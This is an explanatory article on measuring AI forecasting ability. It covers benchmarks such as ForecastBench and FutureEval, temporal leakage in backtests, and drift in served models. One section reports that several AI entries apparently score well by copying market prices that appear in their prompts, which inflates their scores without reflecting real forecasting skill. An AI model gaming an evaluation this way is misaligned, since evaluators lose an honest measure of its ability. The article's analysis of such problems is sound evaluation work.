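The 250 market questions come from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the other 250, called dataset questions, by filling in templates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of political violence. One was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming record a month later. A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

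A new round starts every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, set out the timetable:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the deadline | Software draws the questions from a larger bank |
| Start of deadline day | The organizers publish the questions |
| End of deadline day | Teams must have submitted their forecasts |
| 1 day later | The organizers publish the forecasts |
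| 14 days later | The first questions resolve |
| 50 days later | The system joins the main ranking |

The software draws the questions on a day called the freeze date and saves a "freeze value" for each one, such as the market's current probability or the name of the current record holder. People need the ten days to answer the same questions in a survey, while AI teams see them only on the last day.

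Every night, the software collects new data, resolves questions whose outcomes are now known and updates the rankings. In the original design, it compared forecasts on unresolved market questions with the previous day's market probability, so early scores partly measured agreement with the market.

The institute publishes separate rankings because some systems get more help than others. The Baseline board covers plain models without search, news or market probabilities. On the Tournament board, teams may use any tools, extra training or combination of models, and the institute's own entries receive the market's freeze values. A third, preliminary board gives early results for new entries, based only on dataset questions.

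The Baseline board is the best of the three for measuring change between model releases, because the instructions stay the same and models cannot look anything up. Newer models still have more recent knowledge, though this should matter less for dataset questions, which include the current value.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 200 questions, and Karger and colleagues used the median forecast for each question. The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public.

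| Results | Superforecasters' Brier score | Best AI result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.026 |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (a Cassi AI system and Grok 4.20) | 0.017 |

The superforecasters made their forecasts only once, but their score changed because more of their questions resolved and the institute began adjusting scores for question difficulty. The gap is therefore more informative than either score alone.

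Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by October the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By March, the projected date had moved to March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the Brier Index. These two dates differ only because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

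Models seemed to reach parity sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several Tournament entries were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If the Google DeepMind entry and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 14% of the time.

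Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these a better test of human-like forecasting than dataset questions, which mostly reward looking up data and calculating how often similar things have happened. The distinction is not sharp. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A model can forecast that fairly well from temperature data.

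The institute cautioned that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation across different questions, which gets less reliable every year. It also said that many entries' confidence intervals overlap substantially, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that rankings can change as more questions resolve. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March 2026, but only one still did in April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

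The July result is also hard to attribute to better models, because the Tournament ranking measures how well the whole system forecasts. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Between January and July, the company improved how the system gathers and uses information.

### FutureEval's bots and professionals

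FutureEval is a series of tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus. People and AI systems, called bots, answer the same questions at about the same time, so comparing them doesn't require extrapolating from old human forecasts. FutureEval also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions, while ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions.

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions due to resolve by May. It released a question every two hours and gave the bots 90 minutes to answer each one. Ten people called Pros, whom Metaculus had selected for their records, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots could not copy them.

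Metaculus used the other 198 questions to choose the ten best bots. This avoids picking bots that happened to do well on the questions used for the comparison. It then combined the ten bots' forecasts into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and did the same for the Pros. The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 75%, the bots' score is about −22. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

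| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest score with a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row. A score of −20.03 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. At −0.26, the bots' probability was typically about 0.3% lower.

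The first four scores are consistent with a constant true score of about −15, as Metaculus pointed out, so they do not show that bots were falling further behind. The rise to −1.25 is far too large to be due to chance, but better models are not the only possible cause, because the software around them also improved. Metaculus runs its own bots with a simple standard prompt, and the best of these came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. If new models had been the only change, these bots should have stayed near the top.

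Metaculus's own bots also give a cleaner comparison of models. In spring 2026, it ran 65 of them with the same prompt, most differing only in the model or the search service. GPT-5.1 set to reason at length came first with an average score of 11.32, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at 8.62 with the same kind of setting, though the intervals overlap widely. At its standard setting, GPT-5.1 scored 4.56. In all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, the version set to reason more did better. If two releases are compared at different settings, the difference in their scores could therefore easily come from the setting instead of the model.

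### What a non-significant difference shows

The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and Pros were equally good, chance would produce a difference of at least 0.26 points, in either direction, 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally good. A test with very few questions would usually give a non-significant result even if one side were much better.

The confidence interval is more useful. The summer result is compatible with bots being up to about six points better or worse than the Pros, but not with a gap as large as those of early 2025. The spring interval is narrower, so it also rules out somewhat smaller gaps. The published spring p-value of 0.247 comes from a one-sided test, which makes the evidence of a difference look stronger than in summer. The two-sided p-value, which is comparable with the summer one, is about 0.49.

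Combining both 2026 tournaments gives an average gap of about −1.0 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. Whether the teams count as equal depends on how large a gap matters. The result would support treating them as equal if a forecaster had decided in advance that a gap of up to five points either way was unimportant, but it would be inconclusive for someone who cares about a two-point gap.

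The answer can also depend on what the evaluator compares. In spring, the Pros' and bots' average scores were not significantly different, but the Pros were closer to the truth on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Many of the bots' wins, however, were by larger margins.

Individual results still favored people in the summer. Pros took the top four places in a combined ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The near tie also holds only for the best bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

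### FutureX and Prophet Arena

FutureX, a 2025 test from researchers at ByteDance and several universities, measures how well AI agents that search the web predict future events. Software collects new questions from many websites every day, records the agents' predictions and later retrieves the answers. Some questions are open-ended rather than multiple choice. Because searching is part of the task, the results reflect both how well agents find information and how well they judge it.

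Prophet Arena, from a team at the University of Chicago, takes its questions from prediction markets. It gives every model the same news reports and market data, which removes differences in search. Besides the Brier score, it calculates how much money a model would have made by betting on its forecasts. Repeating the market's probability gives no reason to bet, so it earns no credit on this measure.

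### Copying market prices

The price of a bet on a prediction market can serve as a probability. If a contract costs 36 cents and pays a dollar if a bill passes, traders collectively give the bill about a 36% chance of passing. An AI system that finds the price can submit it as its own forecast.

Karger and colleagues reported how these prices affected scores in the first ForecastBench results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.107 on market questions with the freeze values (the market's probabilities) in its prompt and 0.133 without them. It scored 0.138 on dataset questions both times. The top-performing models all had access to the market's probabilities.

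Bastani and colleagues found clearer evidence of copying in October 2025, when GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions despite being older than several of the others. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point. The researchers wrote that several models copied the prices and that copying revealed little about the models' underlying ability.

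Copying market prices can also hide progress. On market questions, the best Tournament models improved by about 0.015 Brier points a year, compared with 0.036 on the Baseline board, where models get no prices. A weak model with access to prices already does fairly well, so a better model has less room to improve on it. The institute plans to retire the Baseline board, which would remove its clearest record of how plain models improve from one release to the next.

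Good Judgment complained that the July parity announcement did not address whether the top systems were also copying. It cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation of one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers."

### A test against the market

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tried to measure what ForecastBench entries add to the market price. The analysis covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, as of 11 August 2026. Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from each entry's score on each question. Zero means the entry did as well as the market, and a negative number means it did better.

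With 527 tests, luck alone will make some entries seem to beat the market. Dominus therefore used a correction that aims to keep false findings to about 5% of the differences it flags. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but some may have matched or even slightly improved on it. The test uses the market price on the deadline, which is ten days newer. Suppose the price was 70% on the freeze date and 85% on the deadline, and the event then happened. A system that copied the older price would get a Brier score of 0.09 and the newer price would get 0.0225, so the system would appear to do worse than the market by 0.0675. Across 3,175 questions, the older prices scored 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767.

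Dominus also compared the entries on the published ranking with the older prices. Submitting those prices unchanged would earn a Brier Index of 70.93, and 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher. This supports the main point that most systems add nothing to the price, but it does not test whether each difference could be due to chance.

The finding that no entry beat the market is weaker than it sounds, because the analysis would have missed one or two systems that were better than the market, however well they did. To identify a single winner among 527 entries, the correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus estimated the p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot give a value below 0.0005.

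Two entries did beat the market before the correction:

| | Average difference from the market | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus argues that these uncorrected results deserve attention because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system. The institute singled out that system in July because of its high score on many of the same questions, so new questions would give a fairer test.

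The superforecasters had the market prices too, and some used them in their reasoning. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Their Brier score on 57 resolved questions was still better than the market's, at 0.0830 compared with 0.1003 for the deadline prices. Starting from a price is a sensible way to forecast, and a lower score than the market's shows that the forecaster improved on the price.

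### How much prices help, and how to detect copying

The institute runs some of its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Across 30 such comparisons, Dominus found a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.93, so on average the models made their forecasts worse by departing from it.

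No such comparison exists for outside entries, so there is only indirect evidence that they copy the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the market price above 0.95, and nine of them had one above 0.99. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

Close agreement does not prove copying. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, because the outcome was already nearly certain. Two well-informed forecasters working independently would often give almost the same answer to such questions. Agreement on questions with prices near 50% would be stronger evidence of copying, since good forecasters are more likely to disagree on them.

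An evaluator could measure copying directly by giving the same system the true price on some runs and a price changed by 20 percentage points on others, with web search turned off. The system's average forecast would move by the full 20 points if it copied the price, stay the same if it ignored the price, and move by something in between if it sensibly combined the price with other evidence. This would show how much the system relies on the price, but the evaluator would still need resolved questions to learn whether the system's departures from the price improve its forecasts.

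## Forecasts of past events with later information held back

In a backtest, the evaluator asks a model to forecast what happened after a chosen past date and lets it use only information from before that date. Because the outcomes are already known, the evaluator can score the forecasts at once and reuse the questions with another model or prompt. A live forecasting test can take months to produce a score, and nobody can repeat it under the same conditions.

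Suppose that in 2027 an evaluator asks a model to forecast, as of 1 November 2026, whether Tomas Reed will still be mayor of Port Lorne at the end of the year. The council replaced him in December, so the test works only if nothing from after 1 November reaches the model. When later information does reach it, this is called temporal leakage, and Paleka and colleagues describe three ways it can happen. The model's training data may include a report of the December vote. A search limited to earlier dates may return a page that somebody has since updated. The evaluator may also have chosen the question because the mayor changed, and a model could guess that from being asked.

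### How later information gets in

A model's training data may include information from after its stated cutoff. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a good guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. The researchers suggest leaving a few months between the cutoff and the test questions. That is getting harder because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs, so fewer questions have resolved when a new model is ready to test.

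Even when a search is limited to earlier dates, the text of the pages it returns can reveal later information. The Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, but a search limited to January through September of that year returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize.

The order of search results can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 gave prominent results about US politics, although most people linked that date with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even when the pages are old, the search engine ranks them using current knowledge, so removing pages that contain later information would not fix this.

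A question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and an evaluator in 2025 includes the question because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if she had died before reaching that age. A model that knows the year of the test can work this out without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

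Questions written from later news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions without giving it any documents. It answered up to 80% of four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so many of the answers could be guessed from the wording alone.

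### How often date filters fail

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how much later information gets through date-filtered searches, using 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They set the date limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. The language model gpt-oss-120b then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

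About a third of the pages contained information from after the limit. At least one page had a major clue for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These percentages are approximate because the model's ratings exactly matched human ratings on only 76% of 134 pages. Most disagreements were small.

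One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database from 2017 that its owners had kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by not listing an event. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that ran to 2025 listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

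El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff. Each question had at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a major clue or the answer | 0.108 |
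| Only pages with the answer | 0.129 |

The improvement from 0.242 to 0.108 applies only to questions with a severe leak. If 41% of questions had such a leak and the rest were unaffected, the average for the whole test would improve by about 0.055. That is still more than twice the gap between superforecasters and the best AI system in the first round of ForecastBench. The real effect could be smaller, because a model doing its own search might overlook the few revealing pages among a hundred others.

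Later information leaks more often into backtests on older questions. It appeared in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

### Dating a model's reasons

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for leakage in the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Their software splits those reasons into separate claims and searches for the earliest date the public could have known each one. A claim counts as leaked if that date falls after the date of the forecast.

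The software also estimates how much each claim matters. It runs the model again with different subsets of the claims and calculates the average change in the forecast's score when a given claim is added, which is known as the claim's Shapley value. The leakage rate is then

total influence of leaked claims ÷ total influence of all claims

where influence is the size of the Shapley value, ignoring its sign. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first has leaked, the rate is 60%.

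The researchers tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all the models' cutoffs and 827 that resolved after them.

| Questions and setup | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Before the cutoff, date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| After the cutoff, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After the cutoff, date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

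The prompt always told the models to respect the date limit. They could not have learned the outcomes of the later questions in training, so nearly all of the 17% to 18% leakage must have come from the search results.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie also built a system that checks each claim and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. It made the biggest difference where outcomes are hardest to predict without later information. In one task, Qwen3.5-35B ranked groups of five US stocks by their returns over the six months from December 2019, when the pandemic began. The checks lowered its score from 0.704 to 0.613, on a scale where random ordering averages 0.5. Its score hardly changed on 100 US Supreme Court cases, where past rulings are a good guide.

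A low leakage rate is weak evidence that a model's forecasts don't rely on later information, because the method checks only the model's written reasons. If a model ranked a stock using training data that showed its rise in 2020, but justified the ranking with facts from 2019, every claim would pass.

### Adjusting scores for leakage

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to estimate how much leakage has improved a score, so that evaluators can correct for it. They first tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have been trained on the outcomes, yet four did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 Brier points relative to human forecasts.

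A model's forecasts get worse as the questions move further past its cutoff, probably because it knows most about the period just before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie call this legitimate advantage "recency". It produces the same pattern as leakage, and they prove that no number of scores can separate the two without an outside reference.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If leakage raises the forecast to 70%, halfway to 100%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

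One way to check for leakage is to compare scores on events just before and just after a model's known training cutoff. The benefit of recent information should fade gradually, so a sudden worsening of scores at the cutoff suggests leakage. This check assumes that the cutoff date is right and that nothing else changes abruptly there. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, not across the whole test.

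The other reference is a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. As with the contest problems, the evaluator subtracts its change in score from the first model's, which here removes recency as well as question difficulty. Imagine these Brier scores:

| | Before the first model's cutoff | After it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Clean comparison model | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

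The estimated leakage is 0.03, so the adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

This works only if both scores would have changed equally without leakage. That may not be true when the comparison model is weak and has little recent knowledge to lose. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, they found no significant leakage. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo instead, the estimate rose to 0.055.

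They also tested the methods on leakage they had created themselves. They gave two copies of a model the same extra training, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. Stating an outcome in one document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and stating it in 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The true average improvement was 0.024, but the jump at the cutoff was 0.052. Most of the outcomes were "no", so the copy trained on the outcomes had also learned to answer "no" too readily, which worsened its score on later questions and made the jump larger. An evaluator who used that jump to adjust the score would have corrected it by about twice as much as they should have.

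Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in any of the five current models they tested when they used a suitable comparison model. However, their tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more, so they could have missed smaller but important leaks. In a separate comparison with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made live, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). This is the best evidence of leakage in a current model, but it rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the drop was smaller and not significant (0.034) in a comparison with other companies' models.

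### Frozen archives and replayed news

Evaluators can also try to prevent leakage by controlling what a model can read. The company FutureSearch does this by using saved web pages in its benchmark. The original version, described in *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025), stored tens of thousands of pages for each question. The third edition had 1,907 questions when Epoch AI described it in *BTF-3*, and now has 2,386. According to FutureSearch, the search tool used in the second edition sends each query to Google, drops any page without a saved copy and writes new summaries of the rest. This keeps out later edits to the pages, but Google's current ranking still influences which old pages the model sees, as in the "wuhan" example.

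A saved collection of web pages may lack some that a forecaster would have found at the time. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets models search the live web and uses another language model to remove results that are too recent or reveal the answer. On 61 past questions from FutureX, the filter lowered five models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100.

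Some of that fall may come from the filter being too strict because it is given the correct answer. In one case, it removed an article that correctly predicted award nominations two days before the announcement. A forecaster could have used that article at the time. If the filter removes correct predictions and leaves wrong ones, the test becomes harder than real forecasting.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) avoid this by hiding the question and the answer from the model that checks web pages. Their test, FABENCH, has 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. Models can search the checked web pages and an archive of about 20 million news pages, all captured before that date.

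The archive cannot contain later information, so it provides a check on the web results. GPT-6 Astra had a Brier Index of 54.3 without search, 57.6 with the archive alone and 58.4 with both sources. Across eight models, the archive alone gave about four-fifths of the full improvement. Leakage from the web could therefore explain at most about a fifth of the improvement, and some of that fifth probably came from useful pages that the archive lacked.

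A more careful review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had passed the checks but contained later information. If that sample is typical, the checks missed about 1,400 such pages among the roughly 300,000 in the web-only runs, or around three for every five forecasts. Many of them may have had nothing to do with the question being forecast.

Other tests replay the news over time. *FutureSim* (2026) takes models day by day through the first three months of 2026, with 330 questions. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, ask the same question on several fixed dates, with more news available each time. They tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events. With search, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts without search stayed about the same. This suggests that the models were using new evidence, since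 a remembered outcome should help on every date. (These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, because most of the questions have more than two options.)

Even if an archive contains no later information, the choice of questions can bias the results. *Forecast-Dojo* leaves out events whose actual outcome the market already rated as nearly certain. The market beat the best model by 0.498 to 0.546, and its lead might have been larger if those correct forecasts had counted. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests models using old Reddit posts, but Wang, Wang and Deng point out that it keeps only questions for which the posts strongly support the side that later won. A model that follows the majority view on Reddit would do unusually well on these questions.

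### Comparing archived and live scores

If backtests work, systems that do well on them should also do well on live questions. Chai and colleagues compared backtest and live results for 11 runs and found a correlation of 0.92. But the 11 runs came from only five methods, and four of those used GPT-5.4. With five independent results, a correlation of 0.92 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to almost 1. The comparison also covers only one week of live questions.

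Wildman and colleagues reported that their archived tests could produce results comparable to live forecasts. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) adds that archived tests and live forecasts rank systems similarly. FutureSearch's forecaster leads the company's backtest and came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament, which is encouraging but only one example. Even a perfect match in rankings would not show that the scores were right, because leakage could improve every system's score by the same amount.

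### What a backtest can compare

Backtests work best for comparing two methods that use the same model. The model has the same memory in both runs, so much of that memory's effect cancels out. FutureSearch gave GPT-5.5 the same prompt in its own software and in OpenAI's, and the Brier-type score was 0.009 better in OpenAI's. A similar switch to Anthropic's software made no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.8. These comparisons still need a reliable archive, because search leaks may not cancel out in the same way. A method that reads more pages has more chances to find the answer.

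The large number of questions also makes small differences detectable. On 1,810 questions, FutureSearch measured a difference of 0.010 between two systems, with a margin of error of about 0.003. With 300 questions, closer to the size of a live tournament, the margin would be about 0.007.

Comparisons between models are less reliable, because newer models usually have later cutoffs. In the third edition of Bench to the Future, the questions date from late April and May 2026, and the models' cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026. Claude Opus 5 has the latest cutoff and the best score of any single model, at 0.120. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model already knew the outcomes and found no leakage. For example, the model answered none of five questions about major events in May correctly, and its advantage was not concentrated on questions close to its cutoff. FutureSearch accepts,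 however, that more recent knowledge of the news may have helped the model's research.

Comparisons are fairer between models with the same cutoff. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both have a cutoff of January 2026, and they scored 0.132 and 0.142 respectively. The difference is statistically significant, and more recent knowledge is unlikely to explain it.

A backtest is a poor guide to a system's future accuracy, especially if all the questions start from one date, because many outcomes can depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system answering questions about 2025 as of September 2024, before the US presidential election. A system that assumed one candidate would win could score very well or very badly depending on whether it guessed right. They recommend using several starting dates, so that no single event affects every question.

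Developers can also tune a system to a backtest by repeatedly changing the system and keeping the changes that raise its score. FutureSearch acknowledges this risk and treats live tournaments, which other organisations run and score, as the final test of its forecaster.

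## Repeated tests of the same deployed model

A test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and a company can change a model without changing its name. To detect this change, called served-model drift, evaluators ask the same questions again later and compare the answers. The dates of the answers matter here, not the dates of the questions.

The system behind a model's name can change while the name stays the same. A company can train the model further and replace its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It can also edit the model's standing instructions, or quantize the model, which means storing the weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Requests can also go to a different model or a badly configured server, sometimes by accident.

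*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of changes to deployed AI systems. Three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions, because of rogue employees or a bad update. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The company announced this in its changelog, but a researcher who missed the announcement would have tested the wrong model.

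### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of two OpenAI models. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the study shows what an update can do rather than catching a secret one. The latest version of the study gives these results:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
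|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The code results show that a change in behavior can look like a loss of ability. In June, both models put formatting marks around their programs, which kept the grader from running them. With the marks removed, GPT-4 did better than in March, though with only 50 problems that improvement could be due to chance.

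The prompt for the prime number questions told the models to reason step by step, but in June GPT-4 did not, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, the two versions of GPT-4 differed by only 8.6 percentage points in accuracy, instead of 32.9.

### The objection about prime numbers

In the study's first version, all 500 numbers in this task were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and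 that only their guessing had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's March version still scored 84.0%. A model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%, so this result seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because the two tests used different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in 5 or an even digit. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the mixed set.

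A model could therefore score 84% with hardly any ability to test for primes, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 followed such a rule. In one answer, the March version wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although it is 3 × 1,441. The study is good evidence that the models' behaviour changed, but weak evidence that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

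Repeating the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. For example, a service might answer 400 of 500 fixed questions correctly in March (80%) and 380 in September (76%).

| | Right in September | Wrong in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in March** | 370 | 30 |
| **Wrong in March** | 10 | 90 |

If the evaluator treats the scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

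√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) ≈ 2.6 points

The four-point fall is then about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time.

A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the 40 questions whose result changed. If the service had not changed, each of these would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The test gives

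(30 − 10) / √(30 + 10) ≈ 3.2

A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because most questions are easy or hard for the service on both dates, so their difficulty cancels out.

This advantage disappears if the answers vary a lot from one run to the next. If the September results were unrelated to those from March, about 96 answers would change from right to wrong and 76 from wrong to right. The score would still fall by four points, but the paired test would give a z-score of only about 1.5.

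In the medical exam results from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. With these figures, a paired test would need about 280 questions for the fall to reach two standard errors, compared with about 590 for separate samples.

Evaluators should also run the test twice on the same day to see how many answers change by chance. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so randomness explains only a small part of the change.

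Repeating a test often can also help show when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Across its tasks, the notable changes came between March and April and between June and July, which suggests two updates rather than a gradual decline.

### Testing whether two services give the same answers

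A service can change without its accuracy changing, for example by writing in a different style. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares the full range of answers that two services give. The same method can compare one service on two dates.

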